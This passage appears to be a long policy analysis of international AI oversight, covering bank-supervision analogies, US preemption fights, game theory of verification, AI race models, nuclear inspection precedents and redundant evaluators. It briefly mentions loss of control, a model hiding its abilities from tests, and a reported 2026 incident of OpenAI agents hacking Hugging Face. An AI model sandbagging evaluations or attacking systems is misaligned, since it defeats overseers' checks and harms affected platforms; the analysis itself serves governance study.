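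A few large AI developers, like a few large banks, serve customers around the world but answer mainly to their home governments, and their foreign customers may have very little influence. In 2017 the Italian bank UniCredit had 24 percent of the market in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but its business there made up 0.4 percent of its balance sheet. Beck says cooperation between supervisors in such cases is critical for the small country but an afterthought for the bank's home supervisor. A country whose schools and hospitals all rely on one American model could be in the same position if the country accounts for a tiny part of the developer's revenue.

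Beck and Wagner also consider a country that is a financial centre, where much of the harm from bank failures falls abroad. Such a country gains little from joint supervision and may block it even when everyone else would benefit. The United States, as the home of several leading AI developers, has some of the same reasons to prefer independent oversight. The comparison does not hold for catastrophes, since a pandemic, for example, would also harm the developer's home country.

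The bank results also apply less well to AI for two other reasons. A bank usually has a subsidiary in each country, with its own accounts and a local supervisor who can inspect them, whereas an AI developer can serve a country over the internet and keep the model, staff and records at home. Under an agreement to share information, the information would then go mostly from the home country to the foreign institute, unless the foreign institute could test the model itself. Researchers can also use a bank's ordinary accounts to calculate a Z-score, which estimates how close the bank is to failure, but there is no similar measure of a developer's chance of causing a disaster.

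The finding about size is discouraging for AI because the most capable models come from large, complicated companies, which resemble the banks for which cooperation made no measurable difference. However, those banks had an advantage partly because they could move risk among dozens of subsidiaries, which is harder for a developer with one main model. The developer could still train or release that model in a more lenient jurisdiction.

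Users can also switch to models from other countries, even if no developer relocates. If Britain and the United States jointly made their developers block a dangerous use, people who wanted it could download an open-weight model from elsewhere. A model released in country C is available in countries A and B the same day, whereas a bank that shifts its lending to C mostly endangers C.

### Which AI risks cross borders

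Governments don't face one trade-off for AI as a whole, because spillovers and differences vary from risk to risk.

AI help with biological weapons has about the largest spillover possible, since a virus released in one country can reach all the others. Governments' preferences differ only modestly, because although they may disagree about how much legitimate research they will hamper to prevent misuse, none wants a pandemic. The worked example understates the case for joint action because it assumes that each country's strictness adds its own share of safety, when everyone's safety may depend on the most lenient country. If nine countries out of ten make developers block dangerous biology questions, a determined person will use a model from the tenth. A common minimum that includes the tenth would then improve safety much more than extra strictness in the other nine.

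Model theft also crosses borders, because thieves who copy a model's weights in one country can use them in any other. Sound security is much the same everywhere, so allies have little reason to want different rules. But a government whose spies hope to steal a rival's model gains from that rival's weak security, and would not want to help strengthen it. By the same argument, allies would do better with joint standards and rivals with separate ones.

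Loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it, could also have enormous spillovers. But governments disagree about how likely it is. A government that thinks it very unlikely will find almost any rule too strict, so a common rule would be hard to agree on and would seem a poor fit. This disagreement is easier to resolve than a difference in values, because evidence can narrow it. Two governments that cannot yet agree on when to stop a training run could still run the same experiments and share the results.

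Local consumer harm, by contrast, creates few spillovers. If a chatbot sells unsuitable insurance, or a hiring program turns down older applicants, most of the victims live where the company used the system. Countries already differ widely in what they allow insurers and employers to do. A common rule would solve a small spillover problem but override many of those choices, so separate oversight looks better.

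The boundary between local and international harms isn't fixed. A scam aimed at pensioners is local if a local firm runs it and international if a gang abroad does. A flaw in a widely used model can also hurt consumers in fifty countries at once. Each country then has its own reason to act, but only the developer can repair the flaw. Overseers would benefit from telling one another about it, even if their countries keep different consumer laws.

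### Federal and state AI laws in the United States

The same trade-off appears in the American dispute over whether federal law should override, or preempt, state AI laws. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, so the states have written their own. The White House wants to stop them, and Colorado's law is the subject of a court fight.

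Republicans in Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws. In November 2025 they were again circulating language to block enforcement of these laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored a draft bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft also called for audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI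 Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk assessment, with duties that depend on a developer's size. The sponsors' main reason for the bill is to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

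The trade-off between spillovers and local differences gives supporters of national regulation a good argument about the most capable models. A developer makes one model for the whole country, so a state that regulates its development partly decides for everyone else. Lenient rules expose people in other states to danger, and strict rules may delay a useful product for people who had no vote on the delay. If twenty states each required their own audit of the same model, the developer would pay for twenty audits, and the public might learn little more than from two. There is also little reason to think that people in different states differ greatly in how much they want to avoid a pandemic.

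Opponents of overriding state AI laws make a legal argument and a practical one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase these laws. It has contested every federal attempt to override them since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A statute passed by Congress would largely answer this objection, which is about who may override the states.

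The practical objection to a national rule is that it may be too weak. A joint rule does better in the worked example because the joint overseer picks the best rule available, which Congress may not do. With the large spillover, one rule beats separate rules only if it lies between about 4.8 and 9.2 weeks. A rule of 4 weeks would yield a total of 40, less than the 44 that the two countries get by acting separately. A freeze on state laws with no federal standard in their place is worse, because it removes the strict states' rules without raising anyone else's. The June draft was better than such a freeze because it included federal audits, and much of the argument about it was over whether the audits would make up for what the states would lose.

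It also matters which state laws an override covers. The June draft targeted model development, where spillovers between states are largest, and its wording seems to have left many laws about local uses in place. It would probably have frozen California's SB 53, which sets transparency rules for developers. Other laws would be harder to classify. For example, a state might require chatbots to refuse certain conversations with children, and a developer might be able to comply only by changing how it trains the model. Supporters would call the law consumer protection, while the developer would call it a rule on development. The Tech Times headline described the whole draft as a freeze on consumer protections.

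Congress could instead set a federal minimum and let states go further. Beck and Wagner's result supports this, as long as stricter rules in one state don't harm the others. Supporters of a federal override dispute that condition, because a developer may have to change the one model it offers in every state to satisfy the strictest one. Their argument is stronger when a state demands changes to the model itself than when it only asks for a report, which has very little effect on people in other states.

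## Incentives to keep an agreement, and verification

An agreement between two governments can fail even if it benefits both, because each would gain more by breaking it while the other kept it. No world court can force a sovereign state to test its AI models properly, so a joint agreement lasts only while its members find it worth keeping.

Suppose countries A and B promise to hold back every new model for a month of safety tests. The table gives invented payoffs for keeping the promise and for secretly breaking it.

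| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A skips the tests | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by skipping, because skipping lets its developers reach customers a month earlier. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. So A skips testing regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

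### Problems that need different remedies

Many joint arrangements in AI are easier to keep than this one. Choosing common settings for a test, for example, is a pure coordination problem. The institutes may argue about whose settings to adopt, but once they have chosen, none gains by cheating.

In a weakest-link problem, the whole group is only as safe as its least careful member. Suppose ten institutes share a secret set of test questions. If one leaks them, developers can train their models on the answers, and the other nine have guarded the questions for nothing. Suppose also that each institute gives up 1 unit of value to guard the questions and gains 3 if all ten guard them. No institute benefits from cheating if the others are careful, but each has to trust the other nine. If an institute thinks each of the others is 95 percent likely to be careful, the chance that all nine are is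 63 percent, and guarding the questions is worthwhile. At 85 percent each, the chance falls to 23 percent, and a sensible institute would stop guarding them.

In a best-shot problem, the best single effort is enough for everyone. If one institute finds a reliable way to tell when a model is hiding its abilities during a test, and publishes it, all the others can use it. Each would prefer that another institute paid for the research, so it may never be done. Three institutes may also pay for the same discovery without knowing it. The institutes therefore need a way to share costs, and have little need for inspectors.

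Verification, or checking that another party keeps an agreement, matters most in a prisoner's dilemma. It also helps in a weakest-link problem by reassuring careful members that the others are careful too.

### When repeated dealings keep an agreement alive

*Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane, 1985) identifies three conditions that affect whether states cooperate with no authority above them: how far their interests conflict, how much weight the future carries, and how many states are involved. The future matters because states usually deal with each other again, so a government that cheats this year can expect the other government to stop cooperating next year.

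The payoffs determine how much the parties must value the future to keep an agreement. In the example, the payoff for cheating an honest partner (T) is 5, the payoff when both cooperate (R) is 3, and the payoff when both cheat (P) is 1. The discount factor, w, is the value today of one point in the next round. With yearly rounds and a w of 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 of a point now.

Suppose each country cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. A country that always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − w) in total. One that cheats gets T once and P ever after, which is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good if

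w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the bound is 2/4, or 0.5. Countries that value next year's points at less than half of this year's will cheat.

Tit for tat, in which a country copies what the other side did in the previous round, is milder than permanent retaliation. It needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to sustain cooperation here, because a country facing it could alternate between cheating and cooperating.

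The discount factor also includes the chance that the agreement will survive. Suppose a government values next year's points at 95 percent of this year's, but sees a 20 percent chance each year that an election will end the deal. Its discount factor is 0.95 times 0.8, or 0.76. A government that often reverses its policy therefore gives its partners less reason to be honest, even if it never cheats.

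Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explains how institutions can help even when they have no power to punish. They make agreements easier to negotiate, give members information about each other's conduct, and set standards for recognising a breach. They also link issues, so a government that cheats on one agreement loses credibility in others. A testing network of this kind could support an agreement without issuing orders.

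### What verification buys

The bound of 0.5 assumes that each side discovers a breach after one round. If discovery takes k rounds, the cheat collects T for k rounds before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

wᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The discount factor must then be at least 0.71 if discovery takes two rounds and 0.79 if it takes three. The government with a discount factor of 0.76 would keep the agreement if breaches took two years to discover, but break it if they took three. Faster inspection would preserve the agreement even if neither government became more patient or more honest.

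Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition for continuous time, with a "detection lag" in place of the k rounds. If states could notice a breach and respond instantly, they would gain nothing by cheating.

Inspectors may also miss a breach, but even fairly poor inspection can deter patient governments. In the example, if inspectors have a chance p of catching a continuing breach in each round, governments need a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + p) to keep the agreement. That is 0.67 if p is 0.5, 0.8 if p is 0.25, and 0.91 if p is 0.1.

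If retaliation is permanent, a single false alarm can end an agreement that every party is keeping. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each round, this would happen after 20 rounds on average. Governments with imperfect inspectors would do better to investigate before retaliating, although investigating adds to the delay.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on how long a breach takes and what evidence it leaves. Suppose a forbidden training run lasts four months and leaves no trace afterwards. One surprise visit a year would catch it about a third of the time, while monthly visits would always catch it. If the data centre had to keep records that nobody could alter, a yearly visit might be enough.

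### When the winner cannot be punished

All these results assume that the honest country can still retaliate when it discovers the breach. It may not be able to if the cheating country has gained a permanent lead. Fearon notes a similar problem in civil wars, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal may destroy its opponents' ability to respond.

Let q be the chance that the cheating side has secured a permanent lead by the time the other side finds out, and suppose a permanent lead is worth 5 in every later round. The condition for keeping the agreement becomes wᵏ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. The table gives the lowest discount factor w that satisfies it.

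| Chance of a permanent lead | Discovery after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 25 percent | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 40 percent | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 50 percent or more | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Once the chance that cheating brings a permanent lead reaches 50 percent, no amount of patience is enough to sustain the agreement. Patience even begins to work against it, because a patient government also places a high value on leading forever. Quick detection helps more in such a race than in ordinary dealings, because it shortens the period of profitable cheating and also makes a permanent lead less likely.

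The conclusion depends on whether a lead in AI would be permanent. If rivals can copy an advance within months, q is close to zero and the ordinary result holds. The conclusion also depends on whether the lead is worth having. A government that expects a rushed system to escape its control has much less reason to cheat. If both governments expected this, their situation would be closer to a weakest-link problem, in which each mainly needs to know that the other is being careful.

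### Two models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models a race that only one team can win. Each team is assigned a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

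The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to another and is the same for every team in a race. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which the maximum capability is 2, so skill counts for up to twice as much as cutting all precautions.

| Race | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
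|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% risk of disaster | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk mostly rises as the teams learn more. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble than a team that knows nothing, because cutting precautions is the weak team's best chance of winning. When all teams have full information, the leader gambles if the runner-up is close behind. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, just low enough to persuade the runner-up that overtaking isn't worth the danger.

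An exception arises when skill matters little and the teams are less hostile. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if both know everything. The risk is still lowest, at 50 percent, if neither team knows even its own capability.

This result need not contradict the case for verification, because the two concern different information. Armstrong and colleagues consider what teams know about each other's capability without an agreement, while the repeated game concerns what each side knows about the other's conduct under one. An inspector who reports that a rival has done its safety tests makes the agreement safer, but one who also reveals that the rival is two months from a breakthrough may start a race. Ideally, inspectors would confirm the tests without learning much about how good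 the model is, though this is difficult when the test itself measures dangerous skills.

The model's teams can't make agreements, and they settle on safety levels that none can gain by changing alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that governments or teams could escape this by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Merging usually helps, but when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks with safety.

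Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when a race to develop AI needs regulation. In their model, developers choose between safe work and unsafe work, which is faster but risks a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. Developers copy whichever strategy seems to earn more. In a short race, where the final prize far outweighs any earnings along the way, the result depends on the speed gained by unsafe work (s) and the probability of a setback (r).

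Two unsafe developers share the prize just as two safe ones do, but they reach it s times sooner and lose it to a setback with probability r. They are therefore better off both being safe only if s(1 − r) is less than 1. If cutting corners makes work 1.5 times as fast, the setback probability must be above 33 percent. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe work spreads through the population unless the setback probability is above 78 percent.

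Regulation that enforces safety helps when the risk from unsafe work is between 33 and 78 percent, because developers in that range would prefer that everyone was safe but end up working unsafely. Above 78 percent, they become safe without regulation. Below 33 percent, regulation makes them worse off, because the extra speed is worth the risk. With more than two developers, the range in which regulation helps grows, and the range in which developers become safe without it disappears, because one reckless developer can win the race.

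Han and colleagues find that safe work spreads more easily in a long race, where everyday earnings matter more than the final prize. It sometimes spreads too easily, because when the risk is low, encouraging developers to take more risk can raise their total payoff. A regulator would therefore need to know whether the race is near its end, and AI experts disagree about that.

The case against regulating low risks depends on whose losses are included in the model. In the model, a setback hurts the developer who caused it or, in a variant, the other racers too. If most of the harm falls on people outside the race, regulation becomes worthwhile at a much lower probability. A 30 percent chance of losing a company's investment may be a reasonable gamble, but a 30 percent chance of a pandemic is too high to leave unregulated for the sake of innovation. Both race models also assume that safety precautions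 slow development. Developers have a reason to adopt a precaution without an agreement if it makes their product more reliable and easier to sell.

### Patient governments also bargain harder

Axelrod and Keohane's argument suggests that patient governments with good inspectors should find it easy to cooperate. Fearon objects that they must first decide which agreement to enforce. Nearly every treaty could take many forms, and governments disagree over which is best even when any of them would be better than none. He therefore thinks it is misleading to sort international problems into prisoner's dilemmas and coordination games, because in most of them governments first bargain over terms and then have to enforce them.

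In his model, two states choose between two possible deals, one better for each side. Both pay for every day without an agreement, and each hopes the other will give in. Let g be the difference between the better and the worse deal, c₁ and c₂ the two states' costs of having no agreement, and r the rate at which they discount the future. In the case where neither gives in at once, the expected delay is

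g / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − g)).

States that discount the future by 10 percent a year take an average of one year to agree when g is 1 and both costs are 5. The average rises to two years at a discount rate of 5 percent and five years at 2 percent. Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also leads states to hold out longer, because the better deal is worth more to them and waiting is less painful. One side may still concede at once, and compromise offers can shorten the wait.

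The state that loses less without an agreement can hold out longer, so it usually gets the terms it wants. Fearon also finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms has more reason to cheat.

If neither side thinks it could enforce any deal, neither has a reason to bargain seriously. Fearon expects such governments to discuss how monitoring might become possible, to sign vague statements, or not to negotiate at all. This adds to the selection problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised. Researchers who study only serious negotiations will rarely see fear of cheating, because the governments that fear it most never enter them.

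Nuclear arms control in the early Cold War illustrates both obstacles. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory because it expected the inspectors to spy. When an American envoy denied that they would, Nikita Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a mouse in a room with cheese: "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. After six years of talks, they still could not agree on a ban that included underground tests, which would have required inspectors on the ground. Spy satellites arrived in the early 1960s and made it possible to count missile launchers. Serious talks on limiting launchers followed later in the decade.

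Better monitoring might have done little for arms control in the 1950s. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production indefinitely. He wanted to use that advantage in bargaining and saw no reason to give it up for little in return. Fearon concludes that the dispute over terms was a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of checking compliance. A government that expects to win a race may cite problems with verification when it actually does not want to stop.

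### Why large groups find it hard to punish

The number of members matters because punishment also hurts the countries that carry it out. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) studies self-enforcing treaties, in which no member gains by leaving or cheating and the others would want to carry out the punishment they threaten.

Suppose that a country gives up 10 units to carry out careful oversight, which brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 4. If three countries take part, each gets 12 − 10 = 2. If one leaves, the other two would each get 8 − 10 = −2 by carrying on, so they would stop too. The country that left would then get nothing, and because every country can foresee this, none of them leaves.

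With four countries, cooperation is worth more, at 16 − 10 = 6 each, but the agreement is harder to hold together. If one country leaves, the other three still get 2 each by carrying on, so their threat to stop is not believable. The country that left gets 12 for free, compared with 6 if it had stayed.

In this example, 200 countries could sustain full cooperation only if one country's effort gave each country a benefit of about 0.05. Each would then gain about 0.05 or less after subtracting its cost of 10. Barrett concludes that worldwide agreements fully enforce themselves only when the total gain is small. He considers only full cooperation, and a smaller group may still achieve something worthwhile.

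Chayes and Chayes disagreed with Downs, Rocke and Barsoom about why states obey the treaties they have signed. Barrett also takes into account that states are free not to sign. The worst thing a member can do is usually what it would do if it left, so a treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating. Full compliance by members would not solve the problem of states that never joined.

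Negotiators can sometimes change the payoffs. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with countries that did not join, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate had no comparable way to deter countries from staying out. An AI treaty could likewise deny advanced chips to countries outside it, though this would work only if the countries that make them joined and were willing to lose the sales.

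An agreement on AI would be easier to enforce at first because the United States and China make the most powerful models, and two countries can monitor and punish each other more easily than two hundred can. But as developers elsewhere caught up, the two countries would lose more by keeping an agreement to slow down.

### Neighbours who inspect each other's nuclear plants

Brazil and Argentina are one of the best examples of rivals checking each other. Both had military governments in the 1970s, refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and developed uranium enrichment plants outside international inspection. Such plants can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, bomb material.

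After Argentina and Brazil returned to civilian rule, their presidents began to visit each other's sensitive nuclear sites. Argentina's Raúl Alfonsín received Brazil's José Sarney at the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant in 1987, and Sarney invited Alfonsín to a Brazilian plant the following year. In 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency, ABACC, to check that they did. Later that year they signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) so that global inspectors would check as well.

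ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where it is. The inspectors compare the declaration with the operators' records, weigh and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. If uranium is missing, the neighbouring country, which has the most to fear, is therefore among the first to know.

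In repeated-game terms, ABACC shortens the time before cheating is discovered. Argentina and Brazil could also tolerate some delay, since a secret bomb programme would probably take years and would not have left the other country unable to respond. Each expected to live beside the other indefinitely, so both had good reason to value future cooperation.

The agreement has lasted more than thirty years, and neither country has built a nuclear weapon, but it is unclear how much ABACC contributed to this. Argentina and Brazil had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while both still had military governments, and had settled a serious dispute over dams on the Paraná River before that. By 1991 they may have had little wish for a bomb. Inspections could then have served mainly to reassure each country that the other had lost interest too, which is valuable but easier than restraining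 a government that wants to cheat.

ABACC also had to deal with secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to give IAEA inspectors a full view of the centrifuges at its new Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. Brazil and the IAEA agreed to keep much of the machinery hidden but let inspectors track the uranium. An AI agreement would need a similar compromise that lets inspectors check what a developer has done without revealing its methods.

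Uranium, however, is easier to track than AI. It is a physical material that emits radiation, and moving it leaves less at the source. A thief or a dishonest government can copy a model's weights in hours and leave the original in place. Inspectors could more easily count the chips in a data centre, but they could not tell from a count what the chips are computing.

### The United States and China in 2026

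The US and China have much less trust to build on. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed an official AI dialogue. China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*.

The rivalry between the United States and China had not eased by September, and it fits what Armstrong and colleagues call high enmity. Three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of stealing output from American models to train their own, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. Lim and Kok (2026) also report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown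 but still thought a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger.

The two governments nevertheless reached a modest agreement at a summit in Washington later that month. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed the channel, but China's one-page statement gave few details.

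An incident channel is mostly a coordination problem, which helps explain why the two governments could agree on it. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power company in the other, both governments would want to know quickly whether it was an accident. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel required the governments only to acknowledge shared weaknesses, not to build strategic trust first. The danger was real, since in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models.

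A government has less incentive to report its own accident than to ask about another's, because reporting is embarrassing and may reveal how capable a secret system is. It might therefore use the hotline to ask questions but stay silent about its own accidents. Earlier hotlines also give reason for doubt. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

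IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a firmer structure, with a coordinating group and subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Companies would be useful members because they are likely to learn of an incident before their governments do. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the September plan lacked a key element, private-sector involvement. He did not expect the channel to reduce competition.

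Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and the Chinese account said that AI should stay under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement from the talks contained that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

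This looks much like what Fearon predicts when governments doubt they could enforce a serious agreement. They sign general statements and discuss holding talks. A promise of human control over weapons would be especially hard to check, since an outsider can't see whether an officer considered a machine's advice or merely pressed a button. Still, vague agreements sometimes come before deeper ones, as Chayes and Chayes argued about the ozone layer, and two months is too short to judge.

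Verification would matter far more for an agreement that required real sacrifice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the US and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until developers can build superintelligence safely. Verification is central to the plan because the countries do not trust each other and because the technology the plan would delay offers the highest chance of a permanent lead.

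*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what the two countries could check. American, Chinese and European researchers published it through the Safe AI Forum in late November. It first turns broad aims into testable claims. Nobody can verify that a country "develops AI responsibly", but inspectors might be able to verify that a particular data centre ran no training job above an agreed size. It then discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

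*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations scientific advisory board, lists possible measures: protection for whistleblowers, records that are difficult to falsify, and hardware that confirms what a developer's computers have done. It warns that developers' reports about themselves cannot replace outside checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such a proof would answer Khrushchev's objection better than an inspector could, because no inspector would need access.

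A cryptographic proof covers only the computers connected to it. If a government ran a second, secret data centre, even perfect records from the first would not show it. The countries in the agreement would still need a way to find undeclared sites, perhaps by tracking chips and electricity use, and whistleblowers or inspectors to check that the declared equipment was genuine.

Researchers disagree more about how soon verification will be ready than about whether it is possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from a large group based at Oxford, finds that countries could verify many possible agreements without speculative technology, though verifying some of them would first require major investment. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and still need to be tested by governments and companies. If both sides trusted whoever did that research,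 funding it would be a best-shot problem, in which one successful effort is enough for everyone. Since they don't, each side would probably insist on examining the tools itself, and American and Chinese engineers may have to build them together.

Better verification tools would not solve the bargaining problem. Beijing objects to measures that might stop it from catching up, and Trump has said that beating China is what mainly matters in the AI race. A limit that froze both countries at their present level would favour the US, but it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept one that let China catch up first. If American officials reason as Dulles did in 1955, they will prefer to keep racing even if they could verify an agreement.

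## The value of a second, separate judgement

Separate overseers don't need an agreement with each other, so nobody has to negotiate or enforce one. When two overseers judge the same model separately, each can also catch the other's mistakes, an advantage that would remain even if governments trusted each other completely.

### Why duplication can be worth the money

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the American political scientist Martin Landau argued that government needs what engineers call redundancy, or spare capacity that can make up for a fault. He recalled a flight that landed safely despite a rudder problem because the pilot could compensate with other features of the plane. Governments usually try to get rid of duplication, and if two agencies do the same job, an auditor will probably suggest closing one.

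The idea came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, describes his 1956 solution, in which several identical machines receive the same data and the operator accepts the answer that most of them give. The system can then be more reliable than any single machine in it.

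Landau wrote that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" bring "geometric increases in reliability", in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military procurement. Suppose an evaluator misses 20 percent of dangerous AI models. If a second evaluator is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes, both will miss 20 percent of that 20 percent, or 4 percent of the dangerous models. With more evaluators of the same kind, all three would miss 0.8 percent, and all four would miss 0.16 percent. Each new evaluator costs about the same as the last and removes four fifths of the remaining misses.

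Duplication also reveals mistakes. Landau argued that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors, according to Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). The blog gives the example of the US Defense Department, which was paying an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch and had little way of knowing that this was too much until SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million. Likewise, if only one institute tests a model, it may never learn that its test was faulty.

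### When evaluators make the same mistakes

The figure of 4 percent is right only if the two evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. Let p be the share of dangerous models that each misses, and let r be the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The share that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

If p is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the chance that both evaluators miss a model is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 percent. One way to picture r is as the share of cases in which the second evaluator copies the first. If it copies half the time, both miss 20 percent of the models in that half and 4 percent in the other half, which averages 12 percent.

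Anyone who overlooks the correlation between evaluators' errors will underestimate the risk that remains after two clearances. Suppose that 10 percent of models are dangerous and that each evaluator also raises a false alarm on 10 percent of safe models. When one evaluator clears a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10 to 2.4 percent. A second clearance lowers it to 0.5 percent if the evaluators' errors are unrelated, but only to 1.5 percent if the correlation between them (r) is 0.5. Assuming unrelated errors would therefore understate the remaining risk by a factor of almost three.

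Engineers have wrongly relied on backups in aircraft and rockets that could all fail from the same cause. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too big for it to handle. An identical backup failed in the same way within milliseconds.

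Overseers' errors can become correlated in several ways, most obviously through shared tests, because everyone who uses a test misses whatever it cannot detect. Suppose a shared test cannot detect 5 percent of dangerous models, and each of two institutes independently misses 20 percent of the rest. Together they miss 8.8 percent, and a hundred institutes using the same test would still miss 5 percent.

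Shared data from the developer can do as much harm. If a company leaves an important feature out of its description of a model, every institute that relies on the description may overlook it. Evaluators who went to the same universities and worked for the same companies may also think of the same dangers. Downer notes that design teams from similar professional cultures tend to produce similar designs when given the problem in similar terms, even if they work apart.

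Whoever reports first influences everyone who reports later. An evaluator that reads that a respected institute found nothing may stop looking sooner, or may dismiss its own worrying result as a fluke. Evaluators are likely to defer more when the first institute has a better reputation.

Engineers reduce correlated failures by giving each part different inputs. Navy navigators, for example, check a ship's position by satellite and again by landmarks. One AI institute could set a model written questions while another watched novices try to use it in a laboratory. This would help, but probably less than multiplying the two institutes' failure rates would suggest. Downer reports that, in experiments, backups of different designs are safer than identical ones but less safe than they would be if they failed independently. A model that can detect when it is being tested might also hide its abilities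 from both institutes, however different their methods.

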